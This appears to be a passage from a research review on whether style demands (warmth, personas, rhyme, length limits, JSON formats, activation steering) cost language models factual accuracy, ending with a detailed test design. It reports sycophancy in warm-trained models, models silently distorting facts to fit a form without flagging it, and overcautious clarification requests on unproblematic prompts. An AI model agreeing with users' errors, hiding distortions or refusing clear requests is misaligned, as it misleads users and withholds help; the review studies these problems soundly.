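Real activations have many dimensions, but two are enough to show how the measure works. If *s* is (3, 4) and *t* is (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and adding style doesn't move the activation along the truth direction. If *t* is (−4, −3), the cosine is −0.96, and adding style moves the activation almost directly opposite to the truth direction.

Heads that were good at detecting both style and truth had more overlap than other heads. StyliTruth removes the part of the truth direction that overlaps with style, then steers along both directions separately. The comparison of heads uses absolute values, however, which treat −0.96 and +0.96 alike. A positive cosine would mean that adding style pushes the model *towards* truth. The overlap therefore shows that steering for style can disturb truthfulness in these heads, but not that it must reduce it. (The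 reported p-value of 0.0011 is also too small for the reported t-statistic of 2.71, though the difference would probably be significant anyway.)

A more basic problem with the truthfulness scores is that the main table omits the unedited model, so there is no way to tell how much of the low accuracy comes from the steering. Some of it may come from the test and the model, since TruthfulQA is meant to be hard and the model dates from early 2024. In a Chinese version of the experiment, 61% of answers were truthful under a method that barely changed the style, against 11% to 51% under the others, which hints that stronger styling reduces truthfulness. In English, however, the method with the weakest style was less truthful than two methods with a much stronger one.

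The test also seems to have been very small. All the truthfulness scores in the main table are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that it used only 72 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. If so, StyliTruth gave 30 truthful answers in English, and the next-best method gave 25.

Some answers counted as false may instead have been garbled. The question in the paper's main example is which birds can add as well as humans. The steered model's reply begins, "N neth erst been documented that fowls of the feathered sort [can do so]." Shen and colleagues count this as untruthful, but the opening looks like a garbled "never yet", which would make the reply a correct denial.

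Steering can damage text more than a prompt does. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, tested both approaches for general quality across eight styles. Llama 3 8B scored 7.89 out of 10 unedited, 7.62 with a style prompt and 7.13 with the best version of their edit. Their edit permanently changed the model's weights instead of its activations, and they didn't measure truthfulness. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a request for Shakespearean English does as much harm as steering.

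Overlap between directions is plausible, since Glazer and colleagues also found that creativity and wrong answers had similar directions in two small models. But there is still no test of whether an ordinary prompt pushes a current model far enough along such a direction to change its answers.

### Traits nobody asked for

A single style word in a prompt can change more about an answer than the user intended. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 words that researchers often put in chatbot prompts, including "friendly", "expert", "polite" and "efficient". They prompted eight models with each word and compared the answers with neutral ones of about the same length. They used a judge model to pick which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait.

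With Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly version won 37.6% of those comparisons in everyday conversation. It would have won half if "friendly" had no effect on how professional an answer seemed. Across all models and all pairs of different traits, the win rate was on average 16.6 points above or below 50%. Attempts to correct the side effects often weakened the style the user had asked for.

These figures describe how the answers seemed to a judge, not whether they were true. A friendly answer can seem less professional and contain exactly the same facts. (Warm and empathetic styles, which researchers have tested for accuracy, are a separate case.)

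The side effects could still affect what readers believe. The qualities "expert", "professional", "informative" and "helpful" tended to rise together, so a model told to sound like an expert also seemed more informative at the same length. Its answer may have contained more information, or just more technical terms. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas can lead people to overestimate a model's reliability. Readers who can't check a dose or a date have little to judge the answer by except its style.

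## Warm and empathetic tone

Unlike some other styles, a warm tone changes how a speaker treats the listener. People who want to be kind often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting a friend, and a model that learned from human writing might do the same. According to two papers from 2026, models can become less accurate when developers train them to sound warm, but the papers differ on whether the warmth or the training is the cause.

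### Five models trained to sound warmer

The main evidence against warmth comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing any facts. After checking 50 of the rewrites, they fine-tuned five models on the warm versions.

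They then asked the original and warm models the same questions and had GPT-4o mark the free-text answers. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, after adjusting for differences between tasks and models.

Some of the wrong answers supported a myth. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the idea, but a warm model might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Other errors had little to do with pleasing anyone. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes a question about the deadliest war the United States did not fight in. The warm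 GPT-4o named World War II, then added that the country "played a significant role in it".

### Sad users and wrong guesses

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad ("I'm feeling down about everything lately") and shrank to 5.2 points when the user admired the model.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with a user's belief whether or not it is correct. On these questions, warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals, and the gap grew to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

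These averages hide large differences between models. The table, based on the 2025 version, shows how many points errors rose after warm training.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong guess | Sad user, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
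| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The *Nature* abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but on plain questions only Mistral Small had a rise that large, so the range describes the harder conditions better than ordinary use. All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

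### Cold training and warm prompts

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new text contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained their results. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

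Their most important check was to train three of the models (Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was significant in 79% of the conditions.

According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced in the warm rewrites should therefore also appear in the cold ones, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference.

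Asking for warmth in a prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for it. In the 2025 results, the warm prompt raised Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user guessed wrong. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's error rate on plain questions by 4.4 points.

### The case for blaming the training

A cold model is not a neutral control. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment also needed a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. If that training does as much damage as warm training, warmth isn't the cause.

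They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and prepared three versions: the original replies, uniformly warm replies, and replies with an adaptive tone. The adaptive version was direct on factual questions, firm when a user was wrong, professional on medical and safety topics, and warm only when someone needed support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

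Four of their eleven tests use the same question sets as the *Nature* study. They use MASK, the source of that study's conspiracy questions, to test honesty. The model is asked, for example, to write an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax, and it fails if it contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Each cell below shows two changes in percentage points. The first is the change after training on the original replies, and the second is the further change when the replies were warm.

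| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2, −4 | −5, −4 | −14, +9 |
| Misconceptions | −9, 0 | −9, +3 | −3, +1 |
| Medical questions | −2, −1 | −3, −1 | −10, +1 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −16, +8 | +32, +2 | −26, +15 |

This is strong evidence for the reply. Training without any change of tone lowered 11 of the 12 scores. Making the responses warm lowered the score further in only four cases, never by more than 4 points, and raised it in seven.

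Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests, partly from the tests' own practice questions. Even training on uniformly warm replies now did little harm on most tests. DeepSeek's maths score, which had fallen by 27 points after training on the original conversations, didn't change. They conclude in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is", by which they mean the mismatch between the training text and the tasks.

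### Where the reply's own results point back to warmth

The honesty test is an exception to that conclusion. These are the shares of honest responses before and after the matched training:

| Model | Original | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Both trained versions of each model learned from the same user messages, so a mismatch between those messages and the tests can't explain why the warm version did worse in all three families. The test has only 125 items, so DeepSeek's 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are too large for that. Trivia scores hardly changed after the same warm training, so the models seem to have retained the facts but become more likely to give a different answer when pressed.

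However, the adaptive replies also contained firm corrections of users' mistakes. Without a neutral-toned version, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from harm caused by warmth and how much from practice in correcting people.

The matched training also used less than a third as many examples as the earlier training. The warm models lost at most 3 points on trivia, even though the new training set had no counterpart to it, which suggests that the smaller amount of training may have limited the losses as much as the match did.

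Prompts are a cleaner test because they don't change the model's weights. With the warm prompt from the *Nature* study, GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Shi and colleagues note that the trivia test requires an exact match, so a chatty paraphrase of the right answer can count as wrong. Another prompt they tested made the replies even more empathetic, but the model still scored 72.0%. Most of the 11-point fall therefore probably comes from the first prompt's wording or from the scoring, rather than from warmth itself.

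The same warm prompt lowered Llama's score from 55.0% to 42.6% on medical questions and from 74.3% to 57.9% on misconceptions. Both tests were multiple choice, so paraphrasing doesn't explain the drops. A second prompt that produced equally empathetic replies lowered the scores by only 3 and 7 points, so the prompt's wording mattered. Warm prompts also raised honesty from 12% to 44% in GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 50% to 38% in Llama.

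In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points, while its maths score stayed the same. The experiment had only one run and no comparison reward, so it can't show that empathy caused the drops.

The reply's tests may also have missed some of the harm warmth does to truthfulness. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models lost accuracy in free-text answers, but most of these models did as well as before on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The reply used multiple choice for both medical questions and misconceptions, which leaves a model little room to soften a correction. It also never added a wrong guess to a factual question, which is where the *Nature* study found one of its largest effects. Its sycophancy test used opinion questions, on which the three models sided with the user more than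 90% of the time even before training, so they could not get much worse.

The maths scores warrant similar caution. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of the benchmark's problems in the 2025 version of the *Nature* study but 39% in the reply. The reply's sample prompt restricts the answer to a number in JSON, so some of the reported changes may be due to how much working each model wrote, as in the experiments on output formats.

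### Whether the cold models answer the objection

If training on these conversations eroded knowledge regardless of tone, the cold models should have lost accuracy too. On the whole they didn't, which is evidence against much of the objection. The main text of the reply doesn't discuss this result.

The answer has gaps, though. Cold training might make a model more accurate, perhaps by teaching it to state answers plainly, and that gain could hide a loss from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B gives some reason to suspect this, because it improved by 4 to 8 points across the conditions after cold training. The researchers also didn't train cold versions of Mistral Small, which lost the most on plain questions, or Llama 3.1 8B, the model closest in size to those in the reply. For GPT-4o, they had to use a lower learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model) for the cold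 version than for the warm one.

The models in the reply were also trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, as those in the *Nature* study, and at twice the learning rate used for that study's open models. Heavy training could make small models lose knowledge even if lighter training doesn't have that effect on large ones.

The reply's control isn't perfectly neutral either. It kept unchanged the replies that users had saved from ChatGPT by 2023, whereas the warm versions were newly rewritten. If the rewriting also made the replies clearer, the control did more damage than a neutral rewrite would have, which would make warmth look harmless by comparison.

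### Two possible causes

One explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in human writing. A friend who comforts someone rarely corrects them in the next sentence, so a model trained to be warmer may also agree more. People who rate models' answers may strengthen the link by preferring kind answers to correct ones. This explanation fits the extra errors after users' wrong guesses, the losses from prompts alone and the low honesty of uniformly warm models. It fits less well with the errors on trivia and medical questions when the user has expressed no belief to agree with.

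The alternative explanation is that any narrow fine-tuning erodes knowledge, because the changes that teach a model a new style also disturb what it learned before. That fits the damage from training on unchanged replies and the loss of general knowledge in the warm Llama 3.1 8B. It can't explain the losses when warmth comes from a prompt, and it doesn't fit well with the cold models staying accurate. Erosion could still account for some of the apparent sycophancy, since a model that is less sure of the answer may be easier to sway.

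Experiments on models' internals suggest that warmth and agreement are linked, but only loosely. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B along separate directions for warmth and sycophancy. Reducing sycophancy from 85.0 to 46.0 also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5, but this isn't a strong test because warmth rose by only 4.5 points and sycophancy was already near its maximum. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering three models toward false agreement didn't make them flatter users more, and that flattery could also be steered separately.

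Research on prompts is also mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but having a persona often made a model less sycophantic than having none. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in longer conversations with simulated users who kept pressing their view. The models tended to give in, but when told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so their failure rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use.

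Despite this trade-off, a prompt can sometimes increase both honesty and empathy. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, an "accuracy first" prompt raised honesty from 12% to 66% in GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 85% in Llama. Both models' replies were slightly more empathetic than with a plain prompt, though much less so than with the warmest prompts.

### An experiment that could separate them

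A decisive experiment would have one model rewrite the same replies in several tones, with the same facts and similar lengths. One version would be neutral, one warm, and one warm but firm whenever the user is wrong. Researchers would then train copies of a model on each version for the same number of steps and compare their free-text answers, with and without a wrong guess from the user. The two explanations predict different results:

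| Test | If warmth brings agreement | If fine-tuning erodes knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Train on neutral replies | little loss | about as much loss as with warm replies |
| Train on replies that are warm but firm | much of the loss disappears | the loss remains |
| Repeat the missed questions as multiple choice, without the user's guess | the warm model usually picks the right answer | it often still gets them wrong |

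Both causes could contribute, in which case the neutral models would lose some accuracy and the warm ones more. Repeating the training with different numbers of conversations would show whether erosion becomes the main cause as the amount of training increases. A smaller first step would be to train the five models from the *Nature* study on the original replies in its 1,617 conversations, with the same settings and free-text questions. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

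## How to test whether form costs truth

The experiments on rhyme, length, format and persona used different models, questions and scoring methods, so their results are hard to compare. A direct test would give the same model the same content in each form and record what changes. It would need access to a model, a few short scripts and some people to check the scoring.

### Two tasks and ten conditions

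The first task tests faithfulness by having the model rewrite a supplied text in a given form. The texts should be short invented news items like the one about Mill Bridge, so that the model can't fill gaps from memory. Each should include a name, a number, a date, a hedge and a limit on scope (such as "two of its pillars"), so that every kind of distortion can occur.

The second task tests factuality by having the model answer questions from memory and add a sentence of explanation. The researcher keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in plain prose, because otherwise errors caused by ignorance could be mistaken for effects of form. Some should contain a false assumption that the model corrects in prose, since brevity seemed to do the most harm on such questions.

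This selection can create a false result. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and has an even chance of getting each of the others right. It will answer about 750 correctly, but if it answers those 750 again, only about 625 (83%) will be right. Comparing rhymed answers with the first set would therefore show a fall of about 17 points even if rhyme had no effect. If the researcher keeps only questions that the model gets right twice in a row, the expected score on the next attempt rises to 90%. Either way, the rhymed answers should be compared with a fresh set of plain answers.

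The model then writes ten versions of each item, in separate conversations with the same settings.

| Form | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | Plain prose, with no other rule | One paragraph of complete sentences, without lists or markup |
| Rhymed stanza | Four lines with some rhyme | Four lines of eight or nine syllables, with a full rhyme between the second and fourth |
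| 30-word limit | About 30 words | No more than 30 words |
| Fixed format | JSON with one free-text field | JSON with several required fields, each for a few words |
| Persona | A light pirate accent | A pirate who never drops the accent or uses a modern term |

In the persona prompts, testers should ask for the voice only and specify that the facts must be true today. Without that instruction, a false answer might be good role-play.

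### Separating the form from everything that comes with it

A request for rhyme also makes the prompt longer and gives the model one more thing to do. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, can lower accuracy, so some of the loss might have nothing to do with rhyme. The test therefore needs a control prompt with a neutral instruction of equal length, such as a request for British spelling and a blank line at the end. The first study of warmth lacked a similar control, neutral fine-tuning.

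The wording of an instruction can also affect the results. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models two opposing personas at once and compared three ways of framing the request. They also tried several paraphrases of one framing, which showed how much the results varied with wording alone. Using three or four paraphrases of each instruction would measure that variation here.

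The next control is for length, because a rhymed answer may be shorter than a prose one and so contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The researcher can sample ten plain answers to each item and use the one closest in length to the rhymed version. Asking for prose of a certain length instead would add a formal demand. The unmatched comparison is still worth reporting, because users get whatever length the form produces. For the 30-word limit, only the unmatched comparison makes sense, because length is what is being tested.

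### Could the form have held the facts?

If a stanza contains a factual error, either no accurate stanza fits the required form or the model failed to find one. Two further steps help to distinguish these cases.

The first method is two-pass generation. The model writes a plain version, then rewrites it in the required form in a new conversation that contains only the plain version and the required form. As a control, the model should also rewrite some plain versions as plain prose, because rewriting can improve or damage a text whatever its form.

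The second is a search for at least one true text that satisfies the form. A model writes several hundred drafts, a script discards those that break the form, and people check the rest for accuracy. If one valid draft in 100 is true, 300 valid drafts have a 95% chance of including at least one. People can also try for themselves. The following stanza, written as an illustration, meets the strict rule and keeps all five facts about Mill Bridge, including the hedge:

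> The council closed Mill Bridge on Tuesday
> With cracks in two pillars to fix.
> Inspectors had found them already;
> The months of repairs may be six.

It has 26 words, so it also fits the 30-word limit. The form therefore wouldn't be to blame if a model wrote a stanza in which the bridge wrongly reopened in May. Failing to find an accurate stanza would prove much less, because a better writer might still find one.

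| Does the search find a true text? | Two-pass version | Likely reason for an error in the one-pass version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Accurate | The model lost the fact while handling content and form together |
| Yes | Distorted | A true wording exists, but the model didn't find it |
| No | Distorted | The form may be unable to hold the content |

### Counting distortions

Before seeing any outputs, scorers list the atomic facts in each source text. They then list the facts in each output the same way, compare the two lists and label each difference as one of the four kinds of distortion. If the output has Monday where the source has Tuesday, scorers should count one substitution, without adding an omission and an addition.

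Answers to questions need a slightly different rule because they have no source text. The scorer checks the answer and each supporting claim against a reference, and counts an omission only if the output fails to answer the question or leaves out a condition the answer depends on.

Splitting a text into very small facts can separate a claim from its conditions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses this by attaching qualifiers to a core statement. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the population is the core, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. If the year is wrong, the statement loses one point out of three instead of being marked entirely false. Certainty can be a qualifier too. A text that changes "repairs may take six months" to "repairs will take six months" would keep the core but lose the qualifier.

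Models can do the splitting, but people should check a sample. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the best automatic method scored 81.8 out of 100 for word overlap with facts written by people. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model may also alter a claim while splitting it. If the model corrects a wrong date, for example, the score won't count the error.

The main statistical comparison needs one yes-or-no result per item. For the news items, an output could pass if it contains no addition, substitution or shift. A nearly empty stanza would pass this test, so omissions need a separate count. For the questions, an output passes if the answer and all supporting claims are correct.

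### Judges and style

The people or models that check the outputs may react to the form itself. In Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues' *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), changing one important fact in every answer lowered the overall score from a model judge by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, lowered it by 96%.

Newer judges have similar weaknesses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting. On 30 of these pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the humans at 53%.

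Style can also bias people's judgments of accuracy. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), participants thought "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" described human behaviour more accurately than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The difference shrank when the researchers warned them to separate poetic qualities from meaning. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when it made claims as extreme as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy.

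These biases could make styled answers seem more or less truthful than they are. A judge who likes rhyme may overlook errors in a poem, while one who dislikes pirate talk may find errors that aren't there.

### Restating the outputs in plain prose

One remedy is to have another model restate every output in plain prose before anyone judges it. This includes the answers that were already plain, so that any errors the restating introduces can affect both kinds of answer.

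Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested a similar step on consumer complaints. Models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, and AI systems decided what the customer should receive. GPT-4o-mini's decisions were slightly more generous for complaints in the styles of educated and wealthier people. Rewriting all the complaints in one plain style first cut those two gaps by 94% and 87%, but in a second system it reversed the gaps for age and education.

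The restating also changed some facts. Two other models compared a sample of the plain versions with the original complaints. In 6.5% of cases, at least one model found a change that could affect the decision, though both found one in only 0.2%. If the higher figure is right, the errors introduced by restating could exceed the 5-point effect the test is meant to detect.

Hedges are especially likely to be lost when a model rewrites text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, according to a model judge. Across all the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

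Restating a passage may also make such changes harder to notice. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly". Four model judges assessed each passage both with only that change and with all the other sentences also reworded. They were 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to wrongly accept the reworded version as having the same meaning. One judge flagged a change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage.

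Adding a short checklist to the judge's instructions, with items such as negation, certainty, frequency, scope and cause, cut these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Kaliutau didn't test how often the checklist makes judges reject a faithful paraphrase, so the checklist could replace false approvals with false rejections.

The safest approach is to judge names, numbers and other plain facts from the restated text, but hedges and scope from the original output. Belem and colleagues' method is a good model for judging hedges. Their judge compared two texts without being told which was the original, then compared them again in the opposite order. If its two answers conflicted, they counted a tie. The judge's ratings correlated better with the average human rating (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34).

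### Testing the scoring

Even a small difference in how well a judge reads verse and prose can look like an effect of form. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. It would measure a real fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% as a fall from 87.5% to 83.75%. If the same judge wrongly rejects 10% of true stanzas but still only 5% of true prose, and both forms are 90% accurate, the verse will score 4.5 points lower.

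A researcher can measure these error rates by collecting human-verified outputs in each form, planting one error in each of half the outputs, and running them all through the same scoring. The planted errors need to be as subtle as real ones. Priest's two auditing models flagged 98% and 99% of complaints with large deliberate changes, but they disagreed on ordinary rewrites, flagging 3.3% and 11.7%.

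Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends two more checks, which he used when measuring how fine-tuning changed models' behaviour. The first is to sample the same model twice under the same conditions. The method should find no difference between the two samples. The second is to introduce effects of known size and see whether the method detects them. Here, the researcher could plant errors in 2%, 5% and 10% of plain answers. If the scoring can't distinguish 5% from none, it won't detect a 5-point effect of rhyme either.

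### When the model mentions the problem

A stanza with a wrong date misleads readers less if a note says the date is wrong. The scorer should record separately whether each output meets the form, keeps the facts and mentions any conflict between the two. If models silently give up content to meet the form, we should see outputs that meet the form and distort the facts without mentioning the conflict. A model that gives up the rhyme to keep the date should be scored as accurate but as failing the form.

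Research on conflicting instructions suggests that models may often fail to mention a conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, models given two conflicting personas mentioned the conflict in 96% of answers when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but in half of answers when given an ordinary task.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) found the same with contradictory rules, such as asking for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten. When a request contained one or two such conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models in this test, pointed them out in 45% of cases. Conflicts between a form and a fact may be harder to notice, because they appear only when the model tries to write the text.

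Telling models to look for conflicts can make them overcautious. With such an instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests that contained a conflict but also on 40% of those that didn't. Among the four models tested this way, false-alarm rates ranged from 22% to 53%. The feasibility search helps detect this overcaution by identifying items where the form can hold the facts, so a warning that it can't would be wrong.

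If the 30-word limit covers the whole reply, a model can't explain a conflict between the form and the facts without breaking the limit. Half of the prompts could therefore allow a note outside the required form. The other half could omit this permission, because mentioning a note hints that there may be a problem. Afterwards, the researcher can ask the model directly whether the form and the facts were compatible, to learn whether a model that didn't mention the conflict could recognise it.

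### How many items the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% in plain prose to 85% in rhyme. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). The formula then uses 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.8416 for the 80% power.

If each condition uses different items, the number of items per condition is

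n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.8416 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05²

where 0.875 is the average of the two success rates and 0.125 is the average error rate. This gives

n = (0.9167 + 0.3925)² / 0.0025 = 685.6

or 686 items per condition.

Using the same items in both conditions is far more efficient than using different ones, because both conditions then include the same hard items. The right analysis is McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that change from right to wrong with the number that change from wrong to right. Items with the same result in both conditions don't show which condition is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains.

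Suppose that 7% of items turn wrong in rhyme and 2% turn right. The results change for 9% of items, and the net fall is 5 points:

n = [1.96 × √0.09 + 0.8416 × √(0.09 − 0.05²)]² / 0.05²

n = (0.5880 + 0.2490)² / 0.0025 = 280.2

So about 280 items are enough. Slightly different approximations give 275, with the formula in Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), or 283, with the one in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*

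The saving in items depends on how many results change. If 12% of items turned wrong and 7% turned right, the net fall would still be 5 points, but the test would need almost 600 items. A pilot with 100 items would give a rough estimate of how many results change. Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with calculators designed for separate groups. In one of his examples, the test needs 1,028 items, but a natural way of adjusting the output of three common tools gives 515.

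The choice of statistical test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version of the test has considerably less power than the standard version or the mid-p variant.

The full design compares eight conditions with plain prose. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give about a one-third chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the level by eight lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of items needed from 280 to about 460. With two tasks and ten conditions, each model would have to produce about 9,200 outputs, not counting the controls.

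An imperfect judge further raises the number of items needed. If scoring errors make a 5-point fall look like 3.75 points, the test needs at least 78% more items. When a text contains several facts or a question appears in several paraphrases, the analysis should count the whole text or question as one unit, because its parts tend to be right or wrong together. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his tests came from the models' own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than using a better judge.

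### Results that would support or refute the predictions

Three of the four predictions from translation theory need an extra test condition. The rhyme test needs an unrhymed stanza with lines of the same length, because English sentences often put new information at the end, and errors might cluster there even without rhyme. In the format test, the model should answer questions that require reasoning by filling in the same JSON fields in two orders, with the answer either before or after the reasoning.

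The persona test adds a condition in which the character has false beliefs about the subject, such as a medieval physician answering questions about disease. The pirate has no particular views on medicine, so his errors show the effect of a strong accent alone.

| Demand | Result that supports the prediction |
|---|---|
| Rhyme | Rhymed stanzas contain more substitutions and additions than unrhymed ones, mostly in the last few words of rhyming lines |
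| Length | The facts that remain in the 30-word version have lost their hedges more often than in full-length prose |
| Format | Accuracy is lower when the answer comes first, and the reasoning defends the wrong answer |
| Borrowed voice | The physician makes more false claims than the pirate, and they match medieval beliefs |

Evidence that one of these differences is absent or too small to matter would count against the corresponding prediction. Some results would support only part of a prediction. If rhymed stanzas contain more errors but the errors are spread evenly along the lines, rhyme does harm, but not in the way Nabokov's examples suggest. If the pirate makes as many mistakes as the physician, playing any role may distract the model, whatever the character believes.

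A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute a prediction. The researcher should decide in advance how small a fall would be too small to matter, such as 3 points. If 9% of 460 items change, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.7 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would rule out a fall of 3 points but not one of 2.

The feasibility search allows a more direct test of the general theory that a form does harm when few accurate wordings fit it. The number of true drafts it finds for an item roughly measures how many such wordings exist. If the theory is right, distortion should become rarer as this number rises. If a model distorts items with fifty true stanzas as often as items with one, a scarcity of accurate wordings can't be the main cause. A different model should do the searching, because otherwise the number also reflects the tested model's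 skill.

### Comparing remedies

The same items can show which remedies work. The most promising are two-pass generation, reasoning before the answer, checking several drafts for accuracy, permission to relax the form, a list of details to preserve, and a "not stated" option in every required field.

Each remedy should also be tested in plain prose. It narrows the accuracy gap between formally constrained answers and plain ones only if it helps the constrained answers more. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 85% to 89% in rhyme and from 90% to 94% in prose. The rhymed answers have improved, but they are still 5 points less accurate than the prose answers.

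Tests that compare remedies should also give each one the same amount of computing where possible. Three drafts and a check use more computing than a single answer, so a fair comparison would be with a model that reasons for about as long. Otherwise the test may show only that more computing helps.

The test should include runs with reasoning on and runs with it off. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers hardly changed when it could reason first, but shifted steadily with reasoning off. Similarly, a test of rhyme run only with reasoning on might find no harm, and that result wouldn't apply to a product that turns reasoning off.
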